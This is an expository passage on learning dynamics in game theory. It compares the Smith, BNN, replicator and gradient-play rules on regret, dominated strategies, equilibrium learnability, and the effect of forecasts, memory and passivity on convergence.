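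*Finite Composite Games* (Sorin and Wan, 2015) uses the same Smith and BNN equations for populations and for individual players with mixed strategies. One can think of a Smith player as keeping a current action and occasionally comparing it with another, where x gives the probability that each action is the current one at a given time. The comparison requires only the two actions' payoffs. Under the BNN dynamic, the agent also has to know the average payoff, which is hard to find out in a large population but easy to calculate for a single player who knows their own probabilities and the payoff vector.

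### What it means to follow payoffs

Three conditions make the idea of following payoffs precise. The strictest, payoff monotonicity, requires actions with higher payoffs to have higher percentage growth rates, so ẋᵢ/xᵢ > ẋⱼ/xⱼ exactly when pᵢ > pⱼ. The replicator dynamic meets this condition because action i grows at the percentage rate pᵢ − p̄.

Under the Smith and BNN dynamics, an action's share can grow proportionally faster than that of a better-paying action. Suppose 90% of agents use A, which pays 0, 9% use B, which pays 1, and 1% use C, which pays 0.9. Under the Smith dynamic, agents switch from A to C almost as quickly as from A to B, but C starts with far fewer agents, so its share grows proportionally faster. C's share grows at a rate of about 81 times its current size per unit of time, compared with about 10 times for B.

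Positive correlation is weaker. It requires that whenever the strategy is changing,

Σₖ ẋₖpₖ > 0.

The sum is the rate at which the player's average payoff would rise if the payoff vector stayed fixed. An action with a good payoff may lose probability, as long as the overall change would raise the average payoff. In 1993 Swinkels studied nearly the same condition under the name "myopic adjustment". Recent work on stability uses a version that allows the sum to be zero while the strategy moves, but requires the dynamic to be at rest at every Nash equilibrium.

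Sorin and Wan give short proofs that all three dynamics have positive correlation, by writing the sum that defines it as a sum of squares. For the replicator dynamic, this sum is Σₖ xₖ(pₖ − p̄)², the variance of the payoffs. For the Smith dynamic, it is the sum of xⱼ[pᵢ − pⱼ]₊² over all pairs of actions, and for the BNN dynamic, it is Σₖ [pₖ − p̄]₊². If both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability ½, these sums are 0.5625, 1.125 and 0.5625.

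A dynamic satisfies Nash stationarity if its rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. The Smith and BNN dynamics satisfy this condition, but the replicator dynamic satisfies it only when every action is in use. If everyone cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, there is no defector to imitate, so cooperation continues even though defection would give a higher payoff. Sandholm notes that rest points that are not Nash equilibria are never stable and that no path with every action in use can converge to one, but a player who starts close to one will move away slowly.

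When a player's opponent always cooperates, defecting gives the player a payoff 2 higher than cooperating. If the player's probability of defecting starts at zero, it reaches ½ after 0.35 units of time under the Smith dynamic and after 0.5 units under the BNN dynamic, but stays at zero under the replicator dynamic. If the probability starts at one in a million, it takes 6.9 units of time to reach ½ under the replicator dynamic.

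Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications*, call rules that satisfy both positive correlation and Nash stationarity "well-behaved". This broad class includes some combinations of Smith-type and BNN-type rules that few people would recognize as descriptions of behavior. One such rule adds the square of an action's advantage over the current action to the cube and the exponential of its advantage over the average payoff. The two conditions ensure that the change in strategy agrees with payoffs, but a rule is interpretable only if its protocol also explains the behavior.

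Positive correlation can also help researchers infer a rule from behavior. Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras (2023), in *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, try to identify an unknown dynamic from about five observations of a single short run. Because many equations fit so few points, they search only among equations with properties such as positive correlation. This method recovers the true dynamic accurately in several test games. The test data came from known equations, not from people, so the results do not show that people's behavior has positive correlation.

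### Always moving the right way and still losing

With two actions, let x be the probability of the first action and D its payoff minus the second action's payoff. The Smith dynamic becomes

dx/dt = (1 − x)[D]₊ − x[−D]₊

Suppose x starts at 0.1 and D is 1 until x reaches 0.2. Then 1 − x shrinks exponentially from 0.9 to 0.8, which takes log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.118 units of time. D is then −1 until x falls back to 0.1, which takes log 2, or about 0.693 units of time, and the cycle repeats.

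At each moment, the player earns xD more than it would by always playing the second action. While x rises, dx/dt = 1 − x, so the integral of x over this period is the period's length minus the rise in x. While x falls, dx/dt = −x, so the integral is the fall in x.

| | First action better | Second action better | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.118 | 0.693 | 0.811 |
| Earnings compared with always playing the second action | 0.118 − 0.1 = 0.018 | −0.1 | −0.082 |

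In a game where the player earns 1 for matching the opponent's action and 0 otherwise, the opponent can repeat a cycle of playing the first action for 0.118 units of time and the second for 0.693. Always playing the second action would earn the player 0.855 per unit of time, but the Smith player earns 0.753. The player's regret grows by about 0.082 per cycle, or 0.101 per unit of time, so average regret does not vanish. The opponent does not have to watch the player or understand the rule, because the timetable is fixed in advance.

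The loss comes from how the rule weights past payoffs. When D is always 1 or −1, x is the share of past time when the first action was better, with recent time counting more. In the example, the first action is better 14.5% of the time, and the player chooses it 14.5% of the time on average. Psychologists call this probability matching. A player who kept a full record would see that the second action is better overall and play it almost always.

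A replicator player facing the same timetable does that. In every cycle, the log of the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's rises by 0.118 and then falls by 0.693, so x shrinks towards zero. By the bound given earlier, this player's total regret for not having always played the second action never exceeds −log 0.9, or about 0.105, which is little more than the Smith player loses in one cycle.

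The two-action equation for the BNN dynamic is dx/dt = (1 − x)²[D]₊ − x²[−D]₊. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 and back takes 5.14 units of time, because the player is very slow to abandon an action they seldom use. The loss is 0.67 per cycle, or 0.13 per unit of time, which is even worse than under the Smith dynamic.

*Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma, 2025) reports the same ranking in simulations with smoothly changing payoffs. The first action's payoff at time t was sin(t), and the second's was always 0.5. Always choosing the second action gave an average payoff of 0.5, while the Smith dynamic averaged about 0.453 and the BNN dynamic about 0.374. Choosing the action with the higher payoff at each moment would have averaged 0.609.

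A rule can satisfy positive correlation and Nash stationarity and still be no-regret. Gradient play, adjusted to keep probabilities from becoming negative, is an example. Sorin and Wan prove that it has the first two properties, and Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that its total regret is bounded. Half the squared distance between the player's strategy and any fixed strategy y falls at least as fast as regret for y accumulates. Since this quantity starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, total regret never exceeds 1. With two actions, the unadjusted rule is dx/dt = D/2, so for a given size of D, x takes as long to rise from 0.1 to 0.2 as to fall back, and the gains and losses cancel.

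| Rule | Payoff monotonicity | Positive correlation | Nash stationarity | No-regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Yes | Yes | Only when all actions are in use | Yes |
| Smith | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| BNN | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient play | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The replicator's guarantee is sensitive to delays. In another of Abdelraouf and colleagues' simulations, one action had payoff sin(t) and the other −sin(t), so always playing either one would have averaged 0. A replicator player who responded to a delayed, smoothed version of these payoffs averaged about −0.106. By the time the player moved towards an action, that action's payoff had often begun to fall.

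Forgetting past payoffs can also be useful. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the replicator dynamic circles the equilibrium forever, but Sandholm shows that the Smith and BNN dynamics converge to it. Once payoffs settle, a Smith player moves to a best reply and stops accumulating regret, so the difficulty arises when payoffs keep changing.

### A dominated action that never disappears

A strictly dominated action can also survive because payoffs keep changing. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, extended an example by Berger and Hofbauer to the Smith dynamic and many related rules. They began with "bad" rock-paper-scissors, in which a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it. In their simulations, a win is worth 1, a loss −2 and a tie 0. Under the Smith and BNN dynamics, play spirals away from the equilibrium and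 settles into a cycle.

They then added a twin of scissors with exactly the same payoffs. Agents switch to scissors and its twin at equal rates, and an agent using either one is equally likely to leave it, so any difference between the two shares shrinks. Eventually half of the agents using scissors or its twin use the twin. As play cycles, the combined share of the two actions at times rises above one third, so the twin's share rises above one sixth.

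Finally, they lowered the twin's payoff by a small amount d, so that scissors strictly dominates it. This changes the equation only slightly, and the cycle attracts play strongly enough to persist. The "feeble twin" therefore stays in use, and its share still repeatedly exceeds one sixth.

Suppose d is 0.1, 20% of agents play rock, 60% paper, 10% scissors and 10% the twin. The payoffs are then −1 for rock, −0.2 for paper, 0.2 for scissors and 0.1 for the twin. Agents leave rock and paper for scissors at a total rate of 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and for the twin at 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.40. They move from the twin to scissors at a rate of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Most agents who switch to the twin come from actions with much lower payoffs, and the population cycles on to other actions before many of them switch to scissors.

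The penalty does not have to be tiny. In simulations of this game, the twin's share kept returning to at least the following levels:

| Twin's share | Largest penalty d, Smith | Largest penalty d, BNN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The twin does better under the Smith dynamic because agents compare its payoff with their own current payoff, which may be very low. Under the BNN dynamic, they compare its payoff with the average payoff.

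The same cycle can occur when two individual players use the Smith rule and start with the same mixed strategy. As before, each player's average swap regret is at least the penalty d times the average probability that player puts on the twin. Unlike the scripted players who rotated through dominated twins, these players follow a rule that theorists have proposed as a model of behavior.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's main theorem is that, for every dynamic with continuity, positive correlation, Nash stationarity and innovation, there is a game in which a strictly dominated action survives from most starting points. Continuity means that small changes in payoffs or shares have small effects on the motion. Innovation means that, away from equilibrium, some agents start using an unused action if it is a best reply.

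The proof uses a three-action game called the hypnodisk, with the equilibrium at the center of a ring. In the disk enclosed by the ring, payoffs favor actions that are already common, so any dynamic with positive correlation moves outwards. Outside the ring, payoffs favor rare actions, so it moves inwards. In the ring itself, the payoffs change gradually from one pattern to the other, and there is no equilibrium where play could rest. Play therefore enters the ring and circles in it forever. The proof then adds a twin of one action, with identical payoffs. On each trip around the ring, play passes through a region where the action and its twin are both best replies, and innovation keeps the twin's share from vanishing there. Slightly lowering the twin's payoffs then makes it dominated without eliminating it.

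The replicator dynamic avoids this result because an action with no users stays unused. In the game with the feeble twin, the ratio of the twin's share to that of scissors shrinks in proportion to e^(−dt), however the rest of play changes. The property that makes the replicator fail Nash stationarity therefore helps it eliminate dominated actions. In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) proved a broader result for convex monotonic dynamics, under which an action grows more slowly than a mixture of other actions whenever the mixture has a higher payoff. If all actions are in use at the start, these dynamics eliminate every strictly dominated action, even one that only a mixture dominates.

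But elimination by imitation is fragile. Hofbauer and Sandholm combined 90% of the replicator protocol with 10% of the Smith protocol, in a game where a win added 1 to the payoff and a loss subtracted only 1.1, and a slightly worse twin again survived. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, trace the difference to how rules treat rare actions. Agents who pick candidate actions from a list favor rare ones, because a rare action is as likely to come up as a common one, while standard imitation does not favor them. They also found that dominated actions can survive under reasonable forms of imitation that favor rare or frequent actions.

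This is another form of the earlier problem with duplicated actions, because a Smith agent is twice as likely to consider scissors if it is listed twice. Like the replicator, though, the Smith and BNN dynamics are unaffected by bonuses that depend only on the others' actions.

Hofbauer and Sandholm agree with the objection that people who notice a dominated action will stop using it, whatever their usual rule, but they doubt that people always notice. To recognize a dominated action, a person has to compare it with another action in every possible situation, which is difficult in a large game such as choosing a route through a city. People are also most likely to rely on rules of thumb in such games. The objection is more persuasive for a small game with a visible payoff table.

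### Which equilibria can such a rule reach?

Positive correlation permits cycles and dominated actions, but it does rule out some equilibria as places where learning could settle. In generic games, meaning games without payoff coincidences that a tiny change would remove, each equilibrium has an index of either +1 or −1, and those with index −1 are ruled out. The indices add up to +1, so when there are many equilibria, nearly half have index −1.

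Du (2026), in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, gives a formula for the index of an equilibrium in symmetric two-player games. The formula uses the payoff table for the actions in use at the equilibrium, after adding a constant to make all payoffs positive. The index is the sign of this table's determinant if the number of actions in use is odd, and the opposite sign if it is even.

Suppose two players each earn 2 if they choose the same action and 1 if they choose different ones. Each pure equilibrium has a one-entry payoff table with determinant 2, so its index is +1. At the mixed equilibrium, the determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, but each player uses two actions, so the index is −1.

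Du calls an equilibrium learnable if at least one myopic adjustment dynamic makes it asymptotically stable, meaning that play starting close enough stays close and converges to it. Demichelis and Ritzberger proved in 2003 that, in generic games, only equilibria with index +1 can be learnable. In the two-action coordination game, for example, a small majority for A gives A a higher payoff than B, so any myopic adjustment dynamic that moves at all must move away from the mixed equilibrium.

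With more actions, the argument uses determinants. Let y be a small displacement from an equilibrium that uses all n actions. Let By be the resulting payoff differences, measured against the last action, and let Dy be the approximate motion, where D is now a matrix. Stability requires all eigenvalues of D to have negative real parts, so the determinant of D has the sign of (−1)ⁿ⁻¹. Under myopic adjustment, the motion never points against the payoff differences, so the determinants of B and D cannot have opposite signs. The determinant of B must therefore also have the sign of (−1)ⁿ⁻¹, which is equivalent to an index of +1.

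Hofbauer announced in 2003 that the converse also holds in generic two-player games, but his proof never appeared. In June 2026, Du proved it for generic symmetric two-player games, showing that every equilibrium with index +1 is stable under some myopic adjustment dynamic. The restriction to generic games matters because in the coordination game with three actions instead of two, the equilibrium that mixes all three equally has index +1 but is not learnable. It is not learnable because any myopic adjustment dynamic raises the players' common payoff, which is highest at the pure equilibria.

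Du's proof constructs the dynamic. For three actions, the motion is the sum of α times the payoff differences and β times the same differences rotated 90 degrees. The first part improves the payoff and the second leaves it unchanged, so myopic adjustment allows any amount of the second part. The right amount can turn an outward spiral into an inward one.

Bad rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −2, is an example. With rock first and paper second, B has rows (1, −4) and (5, 1). Its determinant is 21, so the equilibrium has index +1. A 2 × 2 matrix gives a stable motion if its determinant is positive and the sum of its diagonal entries is negative. With α = 1 and without the turn, the diagonal sum is 2, so play moves away from the equilibrium. With β = 0.5, the diagonal sum becomes 2 − 0.5 × 9 = −2.5 and the determinant stays positive, so play converges to the equilibrium.

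Exchanging the labels of rock and paper changes nothing that matters to the players, but the sum becomes 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5, and the same rule drives play away from equilibrium. A theorist therefore has to know the game, including how its actions are labeled, before choosing β. It is also hard to explain why a player would make the sideways movement, which brings no immediate gain. The eigenvector in some no-swap-regret rules is easier to interpret, because one can at least describe a player who reconsiders before acting.

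There is no need to design a special rule if the equilibrium meets a much stronger condition. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that earns more against every nearby mixture than that mixture earns against itself. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, proved that if such a strategy also meets a regularity condition, it is asymptotically stable under the Smith, BNN and best-response dynamics. But many games have no such strategy, which is why Hofbauer proposed the weaker idea of learnability.

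Results for a class of rules fixed in advance can be even more restrictive. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* cites several for standard games, showing that an equilibrium is asymptotically stable under such rules only if it is strict, which excludes all mixed equilibria. The index condition also applies only to rules that update strategies based on the current strategies alone. It need not hold for rules that use forecasts or stored averages of payoffs, and Toonsi and Shamma show that such higher-order rules can learn any isolated equilibrium.

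## Rules with forecasts or memory, and the game that simpler rules cannot solve

Most of the rules described so far are uncoupled, meaning they do not use the other players' payoff functions. Many game theorists regard this as a minimum condition for a natural rule, because players can often see what others do but rarely know why. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no simple uncoupled rule can reach Nash equilibrium in every game. Players who remember some past payoffs can avoid this result, but then the memory needs an interpretation too.

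### Three players who want to differ

In the 2003 paper, the change in a player's strategy may depend in almost any way on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function. The change need not raise the player's payoff. A rule that moved everyone straight towards the equilibrium would always reach it, but the rule would not be uncoupled, because finding the equilibrium requires knowing everyone's payoffs.

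The proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each choose A or B. Player 1 earns 1 by differing from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. A player who matches instead earns 0. With three players and two actions, someone always matches and would earn more by switching, so there is no equilibrium without randomizing. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability ½.

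Now suppose player 3 earns 1.2 instead of 1 for choosing A when player 1 chooses B. Player 3 is then indifferent when player 1 chooses A with probability 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545. In the new equilibrium, player 1 chooses A with that probability, and the other two still use ½. But player 1's payoff function is unchanged, and A and B still give player 1 the same expected payoff against player 2's even mixture.

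A rule that reaches equilibrium in both games must let player 1 stay at 0.545 in the new game. If the rule is uncoupled, it must also let player 1 stay at 0.545 in the original game whenever the others play ½. The same is true of every probability close to ½, since some small change in player 3's payoffs makes it player 1's equilibrium strategy. Near the equilibrium, therefore, how far a player's strategy is from its equilibrium value has no direct effect on how fast that strategy changes.

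Close to equilibrium, the rates of change are approximately linear in the three displacements, and a 3 × 3 matrix describes them. By the argument above, all three diagonal entries are zero. Play returns to equilibrium only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. But the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

Under the replicator dynamic, for example, player 1's displacement w₁ changes at a rate of about −½w₂, player 2's at about −½w₃, and player 3's at about −½w₁. The eigenvalues are −0.5 and 0.25 ± 0.43i, which add up to zero. The pair with positive real parts makes play spiral away from the equilibrium.

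Hart and Mas-Colell give a second example, without any randomizing, which shows that the difficulty does not depend on having to learn to randomize. Two players each choose a point in a disk. Near the center, each player's best reply is twice the other's position. Farther out, the incentives include a rotation, which prevents other equilibria. The center is a strict equilibrium, but if both players are 0.1 from it in the same direction, each wants to move out to 0.2. An uncoupled rule has to take a player to the best reply against an opponent who stays put, so two players who follow such rules drive each other outwards.

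The theorem holds even for games with payoffs very close to those in the example, so requiring convergence only in a small neighborhood of that game does not avoid it. The theorem can be avoided by considering only games in which a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. For example, some uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in all two-player zero-sum games. The theorem also assumes that the rule is deterministic, runs in continuous time, responds smoothly to strategies and, when it converges, has only eigenvalues with negative real parts. It therefore does not cover rules that search at random.

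Regret matching is uncoupled and leads to correlated equilibrium, which involves coordination between the players. Nash equilibrium involves no coordination, but uncoupled rules of this kind cannot guarantee it. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, with a grain of salt, a "Coordination Conservation Law" that there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning process. They also point out that players are in Nash equilibrium if they know one another's strategies and their own payoffs, and all choose best replies. Uncoupled rules use the same information, so this information is enough for players to be in equilibrium but not enough for them to reach it.

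A differential equation for the strategies also assumes that the past affects a player only through the current strategies, and this assumption turned out to matter most. Hart and Mas-Colell noted this limitation at the end of their paper and suggested looking at more general settings.

### How a forecast solves the game

Shamma and Arslan (2005), in *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, let players respond to forecasts of payoffs. The players see one another's actions but not one another's payoff functions, so the rules are still uncoupled. With these forecasts, play can converge to the mixed equilibrium of Jordan's game.

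The same idea works for the replicator dynamic. Each player keeps a running average z of the payoff vector p, in which recent payoffs count more:

ż = λ(p − z)

The larger λ is, the more closely z follows p. If an action's payoff rises steadily by 0.1 per unit of time and λ is 10, its average settles 0.01 behind it. Multiplying this gap by λ recovers the rate of increase, 0.1. The player then uses the replicator dynamic with a forecast in place of the current payoffs:

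forecast = p + γλ(p − z)

Here γ is how far ahead the player looks. With γ = 2, the forecast for this action is 0.2 above its current payoff.

Without forecasts, the players in Jordan's game keep overshooting. Player 1 moves towards A for as long as player 2 favors B, even if player 2 is already turning back. With forecasts, player 1 sees the advantage of A shrinking and slows down earlier. The eigenvalues near the equilibrium are:

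| | Without forecasts | With forecasts, λ = 10 and γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | −0.5, 0.25 ± 0.43i | −0.25, −0.28 ± 0.43i, −4.47 ± 8.66i, −20.25 |
| Sum | 0 | −30 |
| Play near the equilibrium | Spirals away | Converges |

Hart and Mas-Colell's argument still applies to the three strategies, whose diagonal entries remain zero. But the system now has three more variables, which are the players' running averages of the difference between the payoffs of A and B. Each average moves towards the current difference at the rate λ, so its diagonal entry is −λ. The eigenvalues add up to −3λ, so they can all have negative real parts.

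The forecasts must not look too far ahead. If λ is very large, play converges when the horizon γ is between 1 and 4. Below that range the players still overshoot, and above it they overreact to small changes in one another's behavior.

In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) relate such forecasts to "optimistic" algorithms in optimization. With discrete rounds and suitable settings, the forecast is the latest payoff plus its change from the previous round. If an action's payoff was 2 in one round and 3 in the next, the player then treats it as 4.

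They also show that one sophisticated player can be enough to stabilize the equilibrium. In their simulation of Jordan's game, two players use ordinary gradient play and the third uses forecasts with λ = 50 and γ = 5. The third player first subtracts a running average from the payoffs and then forecasts what is left, which makes it sensitive to changes in how fast payoffs change. Without the subtraction, a single forecasting player cannot stabilize the equilibrium. The same settings also worked after random changes to the payoffs with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5, but failed after some larger changes.

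### Forecasts and the unit of payoff

Using forecasts does not affect a rule's invariance to bonuses. A bonus that depends only on the other players' actions adds the same amount to every entry of the payoff vector, and therefore to every entry of the forecast, so it cancels out as before.

Rescaling payoffs is more of a problem than before. Toonsi and Shamma prove that if adding a linear forecast or memory to gradient play stabilizes Jordan's game, one can always destabilize it by multiplying one player's payoffs by a suitable factor, either very large or very small. In the example with λ = 10 and γ = 2, play converges only if the factor is between about 0.13 and 6. They call this puzzling because rescaling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium and every preference unchanged.

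Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same factor changes only the speed of the ordinary replicator dynamic, but when players use forecasts, it can change whether play converges. With the forecasts in the example, doubling all payoffs makes the equilibrium unstable, because the players move faster while λ and γ stay the same. To restore convergence, the players would have to change how they forecast.

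### A rule for every equilibrium, but no rule for all of them

With the right kind of memory, players can learn many equilibria besides the one in Jordan's game. Toonsi and Shamma (2026) show that if an equilibrium is regular and every player uses every action in it, some uncoupled version of the replicator dynamic with added memory converges to it from nearby starting points. "Regular" means that, to a first approximation, every small change of strategies changes at least one payoff difference. Almost all games have only regular equilibria.

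The proof treats learning as a control engineering problem. A player's payoffs act as sensor readings, and the player's memory is a controller that adds a correction to the payoffs before the replicator dynamic responds to them. Because the rule is uncoupled, each controller receives only its own player's payoffs. A theorem from 1990 gives the condition under which separate controllers can together stabilize a system. Roughly, for every division of the players into two groups, there must be no growing disturbance that one group cannot influence and the other cannot detect. Toonsi and Shamma prove that every regular equilibrium of this kind meets the condition.

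Each controller starts with a "washout filter", which subtracts a running average from the payoffs. Once payoffs settle, the filter's output fades to zero. The memory therefore affects how players approach an equilibrium but not where the equilibria are.

The result also holds if some players use the replicator dynamic and others use gradient play. A rule that works in one game also works in games with nearly the same payoffs. Players who see only the payoffs they receive can use a version that estimates the missing payoffs in the same way as regret matching. This version converges with positive probability.

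But the theorem lets the theorist choose the memory after seeing the game. Toonsi and Shamma show that no single choice would work for all games, using two four-player games that differ only in who affects whom. Here is a version with two actions, in which each player earns 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise:

| Player | Aim | Other player in the cyclic game | Other player in the pairwise game |
|---|---|---|---|
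| 1 | Match | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Match | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Match | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Differ | 1 | 1 |

Both games have an equilibrium in which every player mixes with probability ½. In the cyclic game, each player responds to the next player around the circle. In the pairwise game, players 2 and 3 play a coordination game only with each other, while players 1 and 4 play matching pennies.

Near the equilibrium, a matrix again describes the rates of change, now with extra rows and columns for the players' memories. A player's rule responds only to payoffs, so it responds to player 4 in the pairwise game exactly as it would to player 2 in the cyclic game. Since the players' own diagonal entries are zero, swapping the columns for players 2 and 4 turns one game's matrix into the other's and reverses the sign of the determinant.

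The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. If all N eigenvalues have negative real parts, the determinant has the sign of (−1)ᴺ, because complex eigenvalues come in pairs with positive products. The two matrices have the same size but determinants of opposite signs, so at most one of the equilibria can be stable. With more actions, the argument needs an odd number of column exchanges, so Toonsi and Shamma require an even number of actions.

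The result applies to all uncoupled rules that respond smoothly to payoffs, have the equilibria as rest points and have a unique resting state for the memory. The memory need not be linear or simple. In the example above, replicator players with suitable forecasts can learn the equilibrium of the cyclic game. In the pairwise game, they would also have to learn to randomize evenly in a coordination game, which they cannot do with forecasts of this kind.

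### The asymptotic best-response property

Because added memory makes rules harder to interpret, Toonsi and Shamma propose testing whether a rule is natural by how a player using it would behave in a very simple environment. Their test, the asymptotic best-response property, requires that whenever the payoff vector converges to a constant, the player's payoff approaches the highest that any action offers. For example, if the payoffs of actions A and B converge to 1 and 0, the player must end up choosing A.

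This is close to requiring no-regret only in environments that settle down. In this example, a player whose average regret vanishes must eventually choose A nearly all the time. The new test requires nothing while payoffs keep changing, so the Smith dynamic and gradient play pass it, as does the replicator dynamic if the player starts with positive probability on every action.

Some rules with an understandable memory fail to settle on the better action. Suppose a player uses exponential weights, but older payoffs gradually count for less in each action's score. If A always gives a payoff of 1 and B always gives 0, the scores settle at 1 and 0, and the player chooses A only 73% of the time.

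The test for added memory depends on whether the memory is internally stable, meaning that its variables settle down when payoffs do. If it is, the memory's correction fades once payoffs settle, and the player ends up following the original rule. Toonsi and Shamma prove that adding linear, internally stable memory to a rule with the asymptotic best-response property preserves that property. The forecasts in Jordan's game are memory of this kind.

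In a coordination game where two players earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, such memory cannot make the mixed equilibrium stable. Toonsi and Shamma derive this from a control-theory result called the parity interlacing principle, but it also follows from the signs of determinants. Under the replicator dynamic without memory, the eigenvalues at this equilibrium are ½ and −½, so the determinant is −¼. Because the memory has no effect when payoffs are constant, the determinant of the full system is −¼ times the determinant of the memory's own part. With k stable memory variables, the memory's determinant has the sign of (−1)ᵏ. The full system has k + 2 variables, so stability would require its determinant to have the same sign, but the factor −¼ gives it the opposite sign.

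The same calculation applies to gradient play at any regular, fully mixed equilibrium with index −1. Players with linear, internally stable memory therefore face the same restriction as players without memory, and only unstable memory avoids it.

Toonsi and Shamma give an example of such memory. In the coordination game, both players start with probability 0.75 on the first action and converge to ½. But suppose player 1 uses the same rule alone, and the first action always has payoff 1 and the second always has payoff 0. The correction makes the first action seem worse by 19 at the start and by about 53 after one unit of time, and the gap continues to grow exponentially. Player 1 abandons the better action and never returns, so regret grows forever. In the coordination game, the other player's reactions prevent this by bringing the two payoffs together. The 2023 paper calls such rules "unsuitable,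 if not irrational, as a model of learning".

Gradient play with internally stable memory can converge to other mixed equilibria. This works in two-player zero-sum games with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, and in games that become zero-sum after adding bonuses and rescaling each player's payoffs. It even works in one coordination game with three actions, although the players must start quite close to the equilibrium. In games made up of two-player interactions, gradient players with this kind of memory still converge to strict equilibria when they start nearby.

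### Passivity and regret

Asymptotic best response only loosely constrains how well a player does while payoffs keep changing. To study that case, researchers have used passivity, another idea from control theory. Engineers call a device passive if it cannot give out more energy than it has received and stored. A circuit of resistors and capacitors is one example.

To apply this to a learner, let x be the player's strategy and y any fixed strategy. The learner is passive if there is a quantity V, never negative and dependent only on the learner's current state, such that over any period from 0 to T

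∫ p · (x − y) dt ≥ V(T) − V(0)

The left side is what the player earned minus what y would have earned, which is the negative of the player's regret for not using y. Regret is therefore at most V(0) − V(T), and so never more than V(0), however long the game lasts. The earlier regret formula for the replicator dynamic is a special case in which V is the relative entropy between y and x and the two sides are equal, which makes the system what engineers call lossless.

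Connecting two passive parts in the right way gives a passive whole, so we can add memory to a learning rule without checking regret from scratch. Abdelraouf and colleagues use this to study a player who is reluctant to depart from recent habits. The player keeps a running average ξ of their own strategy x, and subtracts γ(x − ξ) from the payoffs that go into the scores. An action the player is using more than usual therefore gains score more slowly.

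The stored quantity for this rule is the relative entropy plus (γ/2λ) times the squared distance between ξ and y, where λ is the speed at which ξ adjusts. With two actions, a uniform start and γ = λ = 1, total regret never exceeds log 2 + 0.25, or about 0.94. The player therefore keeps a no-regret guarantee, and can also converge in zero-sum games where the ordinary replicator dynamic cycles forever.

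The 2025 paper left open whether forecasts of payoffs also preserve bounded regret. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) proves that, on every path of payoffs, the replicator dynamic earns at least as much with the forecasts described above as without them. Its regret with forecasts therefore stays within the ordinary version's bound.

The same paper shows that bounded regret alone is not enough to rank learning rules. Suppose A yields 1 and B yields 0 for 100 units of time, and then the payoffs switch for another 100. A replicator player who starts with equal probabilities earns exactly 100, because the lead in score that A builds up in the first half takes all of the second half to cancel. A Smith player, who has no regret guarantee, switches quickly and earns about 198.5. Adding forecasts with γ = 2 raises the replicator player's total only to about 102.

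Passivity also helps to explain convergence. In a contractive game, such as a zero-sum game, shifting strategies towards some actions never raises the payoffs of those actions relative to the ones the players are leaving. Several versions of passivity guarantee that a learner and a contractive game form a stable system. The Smith and BNN dynamics satisfy a version called δ-passivity, which compares rates of change in payoffs and strategies but does not bound regret.

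*Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) proves that replicator players converge to equilibrium in these games from nearby starting points if their added memory is stable and strictly passive, a somewhat stronger condition. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) examines whether passivity is also necessary, and whether it or a related property is sufficient in other games. Passivity probably cannot be sufficient in every game, since stable memory fails in the coordination game.

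### When memory stops describing a learner

A forecast does not have to make a rule harder to explain. Adding up the forecasts over time shows that the replicator player with forecasts chooses actions according to a simple score:

score = total payoff so far + γ × recent average payoff

The player acts as if recent payoffs had continued for another γ units of time. Suppose A has earned 30 in total and recently averaged 1, while B has earned 31 and recently averaged 0.2. Without a forecast, the player is about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely to choose B as A. With γ = 2, A's score is 32 and B's is 31.4, so the player is about 1.8 times as likely to choose A as B. Anyone can understand the rule "look at the whole record, but give extra credit to what has been doing well lately." The habit rule is equally simple to explain.

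Such an explanation is much harder to find for the general memories in Toonsi and Shamma's existence theorem. Four matrices describe how each player's memory evolves and how it affects the payoffs the player responds to. The memory variables need not stand for a forecast, an average or anything else a player might recognize. The 2023 paper does not claim that these rules are interpretable, and it gives no guidance on how players could find the matrices.

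The asymptotic best-response property rules out some of these memories but does not guarantee that the rest can be interpreted. A player with 20 internally stable variables could have the property, yet its behavior while payoffs are changing could be impossible to put into words. Like positive correlation, the property is best seen as a necessary condition, since both admit rules that make no sense as descriptions of behavior.

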